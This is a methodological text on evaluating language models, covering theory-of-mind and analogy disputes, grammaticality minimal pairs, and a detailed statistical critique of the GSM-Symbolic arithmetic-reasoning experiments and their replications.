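Sampled answers are closest to what a user sees, but they vary from run to run. Researchers can remove most of this variation by setting the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. But a model that gives an answer a 51% probability then looks the same as one that gives it 99%. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature shows the difference.

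Forced choice is easier to score, but it hides any answer that is not on the list, as happened with the shape and texture images.

Probabilities can show a shift too small to change the model's answer. But they are often unavailable for closed models, which is why Hu and Frank tested only open ones, and they can be very sensitive to the prompt. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, corrected an earlier result after finding an accidental double space in a prompt. GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36% with one space, but gave "chocolate" 53% with two.

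Ratings can show differences of degree, but a 6 from one person may mean the same as a 4 from another. Researchers often centre and rescale each person's scores before averaging them. Models' scores need similar treatment if one model uses the whole scale and another gives nearly everything a 6 or 7. Rescaling can't recover missing answers, however, and GPT-6 Luna refused to answer far more often when researchers reversed the rating scale.

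Actions are the most demanding measure, since the model has to use what it has worked out. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compared questions and actions on matched items. In the question version, the model read a story and reported where each character believed a person or object was. In the action version, it received the beliefs as goals and had to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For instance, it could give a character a false belief about a coffee machine by letting them see it in the kitchen, sending them out and then moving the machine. The table shows pass rates, calculated from the published counts, for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

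| Model | Questions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Of the four stronger models, GPT-5 scored lowest on questions and by far the highest on actions. When it had to act, it succeeded on 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. A ranking based on questions alone would have been misleading about how well these models perform as agents. Slater and colleagues could not explain why GPT-5 differed, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in that format easier for them.

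A model can answer each question separately in the question version, but in the action version its actions have to achieve all the goals at once. The low scores of Gemini and Claude may therefore reflect poor planning as much as poor reasoning about beliefs. Forty people also did the action tasks, and only GPT-5 outperformed them. But they used a click-and-drag display instead of text, so their scores are a rough benchmark and don't control for the demands of the models' version.

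### Why to compare probabilities within a pair

A grammatical sentence can have a low probability because it says something unusual. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out what follows from this. They treat a sentence s as the expression of a message m, either without a grammatical error (g = 1) or with one (g = 0), and add up all the ways the sentence could have arisen:

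P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Suppose that errors are rare and that each message has only one grammatical wording. If s is the grammatical wording of m, and s′ is the same sentence with one error, then roughly:

- log P(s) ≈ log P(m)
- log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) − c

Here c is the amount by which the error lowers a sentence's log-probability. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves c, because the two sentences share a message. Unrelated sentences have different messages, whose log-probabilities can easily differ by more than c. If c is 7 and two messages have log-probabilities of −20 and −40, the ungrammatical version of the first scores −27, which is still higher than the −40 for the grammatical version of the second.

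The researchers derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

1. The two probabilities in a pair should rise and fall together, and less so when the sentences differ more in meaning. The results largely confirmed this for every model and both languages.
2. The difference in log-probability within a pair should match the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The two differences were correlated in both languages. The match generally weakened for looser pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese.
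3. Probability should separate unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly. The researchers pooled the English sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one. The figure never exceeded 75% (guessing would give 50%), even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence won about 80% of the time.

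The first result is weak evidence for the theory, since two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities in almost any language model. The third is more useful because it answers other linguists' objection that if probability reflects grammar, a single threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The theory explains why no such threshold need exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar. But the 5-gram baseline showed that giving the good sentence in a pair a higher probability doesn't prove that a model uses grammatical structure.

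Asking a model which sentence is better can give a very different result from comparing the probabilities it assigns to each sentence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could represent the structure of English accurately and still be unable to answer a question about grammar.

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared three methods on the same kinds of minimal pair, using versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On syntax, the models scored 56.1% when asked to choose the better sentence. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave a higher score, and a probe of the models' activations gave the highest, 97%. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers about grammar but barely changed the probe's results, which suggests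 that the training mainly helped them handle the question.

He and colleagues go too far in treating the probe as a reliable measure of competence, because the model may not use what the probe finds. They tested the probe with a fixed random vector in place of each sentence's activations. But random vectors contain nothing about the words, so this test can't show whether the probe relies on a surface cue shared by many of the ungrammatical sentences. A probe given only the words would be a better baseline. In any case, someone who wants a model to correct essays needs to know how well it answers when asked.

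### The dispute over false-belief stories

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it with stories in which a character has a false belief. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Such a child will say that John will look in the basket when he comes back.

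In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski gave such stories to 11 language models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new items to prevent the models from relying on memorised ones. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same share as six-year-old children. Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the standard tests don't measure it.

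Ullman was responding to an earlier version of this work, which reported success with GPT-3.5. He altered the stories so that the character should no longer have the false belief, or so that the question was about someone who knew the truth. GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the same answer as for the original stories.

| Altered story | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
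| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | First container | 97% |
| Mark tells John by phone that he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
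| The question is where Mark thinks the cat is | First container | 99% |

These are the probabilities for "She believes that the bag is full of..." and "John (or Mark) thinks that the cat is in the...". When Ullman ended the transparent-bag prompt with "She loves eating..." instead, "popcorn" became the more likely answer, so even here the result depended on the prompt's wording.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine can answer 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, we shouldn't credit it with knowing how to multiply just because it scores well on a test of mostly easy questions.

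But the altered stories also require new skills. To solve the one about the transparent bag, a model has to work out that Sam can see through the plastic, looks at the contents while reading the label, and recognises them. Ullman later helped to make this case in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which recommends that researchers list the extra demands of each test, add controls for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

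Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, which undermines the assumption that the alterations are trivial. But Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that the models still did significantly worse than people, so the difficulty of the alterations doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, removed the demands one at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers, swapped which item was inside and which was on the label, and sampled 20 answers to each story. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the label was misleading it. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story said that the character looked at the container after reading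 the label, and to 90% when it said she looked and recognised what was inside.

The last hint added words and mentioned a mental state, either of which might have raised accuracy. Accuracy was only 27% in a control version where she recognised what the label said, and 56% in another where she visualised the contents. So most of the improvement came from telling the model that she recognised the contents.

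Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but lacked a robust theory of mind. However, the hint supplies much of the mental state that the model was supposed to infer, because someone who recognises popcorn knows that it is popcorn. It would be useful to ask the model separately what Sam can see. If it answered "popcorn" to that question but "chocolate" when asked what she believes, the model would be failing to infer beliefs from what someone sees, which is a central part of theory of mind. If it couldn't say what she sees, we would learn little from the failure about its understanding of beliefs.

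Researchers also need stories in which the character's belief is true. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to check basic comprehension. However, children who have just learned to pass false-belief tests often start failing true-belief ones. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, describe two explanations. The children may be using a simple rule about who saw what, or they may understand beliefs but find it confusing to be asked something so obvious. A model's failure on a true-belief story could be ambiguous in the same way.

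Newer models handle most of Ullman's changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven changes and scored both the answers and the explanations. Four of the stories used transparent containers or replaced "in" with "on" in the transfer task. On the other ten, Claude scored 100% with reasoning turned on and 70% with it turned off, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 Mini each scored 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. On those four, GPT-5 scored 25% and the rest scored zero.

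In one of those four, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It may have given the usual answer to such tasks and ignored that the flower was now in plain view. But Claude's answer is reasonable if the question is about where Adu will look first, before seeing the flower. We would need people's answers to the same stories to tell whether the problem was in the models or the items. The scores are also very rough, because there were only two stories per change.

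The scoring probably overstated the performance of Claude without reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. de Haan and colleagues gave half credit for such corrections. That is reasonable for measuring what the model can work out, but the follow-up question may have been a hint, and an ordinary user might not have asked it.

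A model's success on the altered stories doesn't show how it solves them. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls to rule out simple learned associations. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components in Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components responded to out-of-date photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs. This suggests that the model uses something more general than a memorised story, though it may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

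### The dispute over letter-string analogies

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-3 problems like this, along with number patterns and verbal analogies. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of them, and they concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged.

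Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the rules but gave the models a shuffled alphabet, or one made of symbols, in the prompt. For example, if the new alphabet starts m q a t f z, and m q a t changes to m q a f, then q a t f should change to q a t z. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models relied on familiar material and lacked the general ability.

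In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require counting. A model has seen the ordinary alphabet so often that it doesn't have to work out which letter follows l. With a shuffled alphabet, it has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

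Lewis and Mitchell's human participants coped with the same shuffled alphabets, but people can run a finger along a printed list, so counting may have been much easier for them. Lewis and Mitchell also tested this skill separately by asking the models which letter came next or before in the new alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. This weakens the counting explanation, though naming one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several letters while looking for a rule.

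A closer check would give the model the rule, such as "replace the last letter with the next one in this alphabet", and ask it only to apply the rule to the same strings. If the model failed, the alphabet would be the obstacle. If it succeeded but failed the full problem, the difficulty would be finding the rule.

The code result is good evidence for Webb and colleagues' claim because a program can look up positions, but the model has to write in the rule for using them. Researchers should still read the programs to check what they did. The result is also for GPT-4, while the original claim was about GPT-3, which may have lacked this ability. And it doesn't change Lewis and Mitchell's finding that, without the tool, all three models became much less reliable when the alphabet was changed, while people were hardly affected.

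## Deciding whether a difference is real: the case of school arithmetic problems

A model's score can fall after an edit because the model relied on something the edit changed. It can also fall because the new items are harder, because the answer key is wrong, or by chance. All four explanations have come up in a long dispute about school arithmetic problems. It began when researchers, most of them at Apple, changed the names and numbers in a popular test and concluded that language models probably don't reason.

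### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school word problems, so a model may have seen the problems and their answers in training. To get round this, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each slot has a permitted range, and further rules ensure, for example, that the answer is a whole number. Filling each template in 50 ways gave 5,000 new problems, or 50 tests of 100 problems each.

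They gave these tests to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an added clause meant to be irrelevant. In one problem of the second kind, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the small ones and answered 185.

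| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse on the new problems than on the originals. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers had a larger effect. Adding irrelevant clauses hurt performance far more, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the clause, generally didn't help.

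Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training. They also hypothesised that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They allowed that a model can match fairly abstract patterns of reasoning rather than simply recite answers. But they argued that new numbers or a remark about small kiwis would not confuse a solver that understood the problem.

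GPT-4o's score hardly changed with new names and numbers, so the case against it rests mainly on the irrelevant clauses.

### How much could be chance

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the 50 new tests, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.38 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare the two figures. The average of 50 tests has a standard error of 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points, so the original score is more than 12 standard errors above it. Nearly all the drops they tested were significant by this method.

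But the method treats 88% as exact, even though it comes from a single test of 100 problems. The standard error of such a score is √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 3.2 points, so another 100 problems of the same kind could easily have given 85% or 91%.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) allowed for this uncertainty by using Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference. Three did worse on the new problems and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. When they pooled sets of seven models from different families or versions, they found weak evidence of an overall drop. Every model did significantly worse when problems included irrelevant clauses.

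Two of the four significant results rest on doubtful numbers. The published table gives Gemma-7b a score of 25.6% on the new problems, with a standard deviation of 3.25, and gives identical figures for Gemma-7b-it, a version trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B also has the same figures as its instruction-trained version. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in which Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the new ones, so the largest drop in the original study shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. Llama 3 8B, which had appeared to do better on the new problems, did worse in the repeat, scoring 55.0% on the originals and 47.4% on the new ones.

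Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that a model's score varied so much among the 50 tests, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that this variation is unsurprising. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82.1% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 tests would typically be about 17 points apart.

They also attribute the wider spread on harder problems to chance variation, which grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. Chance can't fully explain it, because the standard deviation with 100 independent answers can't exceed 5 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's was 6.3 on the problems with two extra conditions.

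Part of the disagreement is about what good reasoning should look like. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a pupil who understands a problem solves every version of it, apart from rare slips, rather than having an 82% chance of solving it. On this view, any variation counts against the model. But a model that reasons correctly and sometimes miscalculates would also get varying results, so variation alone can't show which kind of mistake the model makes.

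### Why 5,000 problems are not 5,000 independent items

Fifty versions of one problem are not as informative as 50 different problems. A model that can solve one version can probably solve most of the others, so the answers come in *clusters*. If each cluster has m items and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the *design effect*:

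design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.5. With 50 versions per template, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 problems then give about as much information as 5,000/25.5 ≈ 196 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error of the average is 2.9 points, whereas ignoring the clusters would give 0.6.

An assumed correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some models. Each of the 50 tests has one version of every template, so differences in difficulty between templates don't make the test scores vary. The more the templates differ in difficulty, the less the scores vary than they would if answers were independent. The published standard deviations give a correlation of about 0.5 for Phi-2 and 0.2 for Phi-3.5-mini.

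Although clustering makes each average less certain, it can make the comparison more certain, because the originals and the new problems come from the same templates. A hard template lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. For a model that scores around 80%, with ρ at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points if the analysis uses the pairing and 4.9 if it treats the two sets as coming from unrelated templates. Fisher's test doesn't use the pairing, so it can miss real drops.

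Writing more versions of the same 100 problems would hardly reduce the remaining uncertainty, most of which comes from having only one answer to each original problem. Even an unlimited number of new versions would leave a standard error of 2.8 points, though adding more templates would reduce it.

### A model that allows for the templates

Długosz and colleagues used a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates the effect of interest while allowing each cluster its own starting level. In the usual shorthand, their model is:

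Correct ~ Variant + (1|template)

Written out, it gives the log-odds that a language model solves a problem from template t:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + u_t

*Variant* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The term u_t is how much easier or harder template t is than average. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of using a new version of the same problem, and e^β₁ is the *odds ratio*. The same odds ratio has little effect on the chance of success when the model nearly always solves the problem. For example, an odds ratio of 0.43 reduces an 80% chance of success (odds of 4:1) to 63% (1.72:1), but reduces a 99% chance (99:1) only to about 98% (43:1).

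They tested 20 of the original 25 models, all of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the regression 2,000 times for each model, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with replacement. They drew whole templates to keep each template's answers together, since drawing individual answers would have repeated the mistake of treating them as independent.

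Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. The templates also differed greatly in difficulty. For every model, the odds of success on a template one standard deviation easier than average were at least nine times the odds on an average template.

A simpler method is to average the results for each template and compare the 100 pairs of averages. Any standard paired test works, because each template contributes one pair. This method gives less detail than the regression but avoids the main error.

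### Many tests, and claims of no effect

At the usual threshold of 0.05, 20 tests of effects that don't exist will produce one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction limits this risk. It multiplies the smallest of the 20 p-values by 20, the next by 19, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. In the study by Długosz and colleagues, only Phi-2's drop remained significant after this correction, and it was by far the largest, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

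Nineteen of the 20 other models also scored lower on the new problems, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. So many drops would be very unlikely if each model were equally likely to score higher or lower, independently of the others. The results aren't independent, since all the models answered the same problems, but the consistent direction is still evidence that the new problems were harder for these models as a group, though it doesn't show why.

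The individual tests also have low statistical power. If a model's true drop is 3 points and the standard error is 2.9, a test at the 0.05 level will detect it only about 18% of the time. The number of significant results therefore depends as much on how many problems were used as on the models.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, ideally before seeing the data. If this margin is 3 points, they can claim equivalence at the 0.05 level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3.

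With a standard error of 2.9 points, the 90% interval extends 4.7 points either side of the estimate, so even a model with identical scores on the two sets would fail this equivalence test. Passing would require about 250 templates if the measured difference were exactly zero, and more otherwise. In any test of invariance, a small sample makes it easy to get a result of "no significant change".

### Larger numbers

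Even a drop clearly larger than chance may not be due to the change researchers had in mind. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template printed as an illustration in *GSM-Symbolic* couldn't have produced the original problem it was based on. That problem has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template only allows totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200. Even a model that understood both problems perfectly would have more digits to add correctly in the new one.

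They estimated the effect for this template from the models' accuracy on simple sums. Number ranges closer to the original numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 82.1% to 86.6%. For the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, the chance would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They acknowledged that the new problems had more three-digit answers but showed that Gemma2-9b could add such numbers almost perfectly. In the written solutions of its instruction-trained version, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. This small difference grows over a solution with several calculations. If errors are independent, the chance of getting four calculations right would be 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new problems. That gap of 2.3 points matters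 because the drop to be explained is only a few points.

Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in every problem by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A problem with the numbers 20 and 50 has a γ of 3, and one with 200 and 500 has a γ of 5. The measure counts only whole numbers written in digits. The new problems contained larger numbers overall. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the new problems.

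They then added γ to the regression, so that the *Variant* term compares problems with numbers of similar size. The table gives the results for the eight models that had shown a significant drop, before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Odds ratio for new versions | After allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
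| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Długosz and colleagues correctly say that number size accounts for significance in half of these cases, but this doesn't mean that it explains the drop in those four models. Gemma-2b's odds ratio barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.49, while its p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08, past the significance threshold. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved much closer to 1, so larger numbers plausibly explain much of its drop.

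Phi-2 provides more direct evidence. When the researchers asked it to write a short Python program and let a computer do the arithmetic, its score on the new problems rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63.0% on the originals. Rewording the solved examples in the prompt without code still left a significant drop. So Phi-2 could usually set up the new problems correctly but was bad at the calculations. The drop that remained after every statistical correction was therefore probably due mainly to arithmetic, even though the crude measure γ accounted for only part of it.

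A cleaner experiment would replace each number with another of the same length and keep the calculations equally difficult. A remembered answer would then be wrong, so a drop in accuracy would be much better evidence that the model had memorised the original problems.

### Repeating the original and choosing the items

An *unedited re-run*, which repeats the original items, is the simplest control for chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each item. Its expected score is the same on two runs, but it will be right on one run and wrong on the other for 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of items. If an edit also changes the outcome for 32% of items, it may have had no effect. Researchers who report how many answers changed after an edit should report the same figure for a re-run.

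Re-running a prompt is less informative when the temperature is zero, as it was for most models in *GSM-Symbolic*. A model that succeeded by luck because of the exact wording or numbers will succeed again when given the same prompt. Sampling at a higher temperature, or using several harmless rewordings, better shows how reliable the original success was. The o1 models did not allow the temperature to be fixed, and their answers to the same prompt varied, so some of the spread in their results did not come from the edits.

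Choosing items by their results creates a larger problem. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 items, and researchers keep the 800 it solves. Its baseline on these is 100% by construction. If they rerun those 800 unedited, the model will solve about 640, or 80%, and appear to have lost 20 points. This is *regression to the mean*. The model solved some of the items by luck and will miss some of them on the next run.

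The size of the false drop depends on how much the items differ. If p is the model's chance of solving an item and E is the average over all items, the expected accuracy on a re-run of the items it solved once is:

E(p²)/E(p)

If p is 0.8 for every item, the expected re-run accuracy on the items solved in the first run is 0.64/0.8 = 80%. If the model always solves 60% of the items and has an even chance on each of the others, its average is still 80%, but the expected re-run accuracy is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, so the false drop is 12.5 points. There would be no false drop if the model always solved 80% of the items and never solved the others. It is safest to keep all the items. Otherwise, researchers should select items with one run and measure the baseline with another. The same applies to tests on program code that keep only items with perfect baselines.

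Mirzadeh and colleagues' reply to critics has a version of this problem. They took problems that Gemma2-9b had solved in the original form and changed only the names. They argued that a perfect reasoner should solve every renamed version. The model didn't, which shows that it was not a perfect reasoner. But they chose problems that the model had solved once, so we would expect some failures on the renamed versions even if the names had no systematic effect.

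The same thing can happen when researchers select models. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models with significant drops, and for five of them the drop was no longer significant in any format. With the first format, which only reworded the solved examples, the average drop in the eight models fell from 9.2 points to 4.0. They think the changes suggest that different models have different weaknesses. But models selected for large drops would tend to have smaller ones on any second measurement. Running the other 12 models with the new prompts would help separate these explanations, because a general effect of the prompts should reduce their drops too.

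### Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

Chance and larger numbers can't explain a fall from 94.9% to 63.1%. However, the falls show a failure of reasoning only if a careful reader would ignore the added clauses, and this is clearer in some of the published examples than in others. In one, someone buys school supplies at stated prices, and the added clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10%, which is plainly wrong. In another, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left out the donated items, which the intended answer includes, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the donation is in the question.

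In March 2026, independent researchers repeated this part of the experiment on two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 made new ones by adding clauses to 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Of these, 945 were usable, and the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then labelled each added clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. Only 117 of the 945 were labelled truly irrelevant. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops differed significantly from zero.

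One of the clauses that failed the audit was about officials reclassifying three of a basketball player's shots as worth two points instead of three, which could change the answer. One that passed was about a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, which did not apply because the buyer wanted fewer.

This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the drop in the new version of the test, but the audit may have been too strict. It also rejected a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which most people would probably ignore if the question asked about today's price. An AI auditor may call a clause ambiguous because it confuses AI models. If so, the audit removed the items that reveal the weakness, and the small drop on the rest is partly a selection effect.

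Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and passed 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because GPT-5.5 was much stricter. If kappa was calculated only from accept/reject decisions, two auditors with these pass rates could not score above about 0.4. The drops were close to zero with either auditor's selection, so the result depends less on GPT-5.5's threshold. However, both auditors were AI models and could make the same mistakes.

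The replication also doesn't establish that truly irrelevant clauses have no effect. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, even before accounting for clustering, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Nor does the replication show what proportion of the original clauses were ambiguous. It would be most useful to give the rejected questions to people who don't know the purpose of the test, for the same reason that researchers check edited items blind. If people also subtract the small kiwis, the intended answer is too narrow; otherwise, the models have made a real mistake.

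A separate test on the same 100 GSM8K problems used an AI judge to check that inserted sentences were irrelevant. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reports that GPT-4o-mini performed badly when the problems had extra context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well. This suggests that some models are distracted even by sentences that an AI judge has found irrelevant. But the study counts a model as failing only when its accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline, so a fall from 95% to 80% would not count as a failure.

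Other researchers continue to treat the errors as failures. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) looks for the components that cause a model to get a problem wrong when it contains an irrelevant clause. If some of the clauses are ambiguous, researchers could mistake the components that interpret a speaker's intention for a fault in the arithmetic.

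### New stories with the same answers

Newer models still lose some accuracy on edited problems. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and settings, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on several versions of the same 100 problems. On the GSM-Symbolic versions, all 14 scored lower than on the originals, by an average of 2.4 points. Seven of the drops were significant, but applying the Holm correction to the published p-values leaves only one, for Llama 4 Maverick. Simple paraphrases lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points, and none of those drops was significant.

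Some of the 2.4 points may be due to faulty problems. In one GSM-Symbolic item, a man catches six cod, and the task is to work out what he will earn by selling them all. The problem gives the weights of only the first, second and last, so it cannot be solved. Another version of the same template has four cod and the same fault. Each template makes up 1% of the test, so one bad template can lower a score by up to one point.

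Singh and colleagues' own edits change the story but keep the numbers and the answer. For example, a problem about the spread of a disease becomes one about the spread of a rumour. AI models wrote the new versions, and people checked all of them. Changing the story is a different test from adding an irrelevant clause, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't contradict the audited replication. It would show that a model's success depends partly on the setting of a problem, even when the calculation is the same.

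The size of the drop depends heavily on which new problems the researchers kept. They first gave the problems to three other models. They could then remove any that all three solved, unless the wording was moderately similar to the original. A stricter filter removed more of these easy problems.

| Filter | Problems kept | Average drop for new stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points |
| Mild | 498 | 2.8 points |
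| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points |
| Strictest | 111 | 12.0 points |

Every row has the same tested models and leaves the remaining problems unchanged, so only the selection differs. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so removing the easy ones lowers every model's score. Using different models for the filter prevents a model from selecting its own failures but doesn't remove this bias. The filter in the clause audit may have made the drop too small, whereas this one makes it larger. The main results use the medium filter. Without a filter, the drop is 2.3 points, only about one point more than the drop for paraphrases. To use the filtered figures fairly, the researchers would have to apply the same filter to the paraphrases and measure the drop in those scores.

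Without the filter, 11 of the 14 drops were still significant before correction for multiple tests, so the edits probably do have a small effect. When Singh and colleagues combined new stories with the new names and numbers of GSM-Symbolic, the average drop without filtering was 4.0 points. But some of the new stories require an extra calculation. In one original problem, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11. The rewritten version says she has 1% left, so the model must calculate the $11 first.

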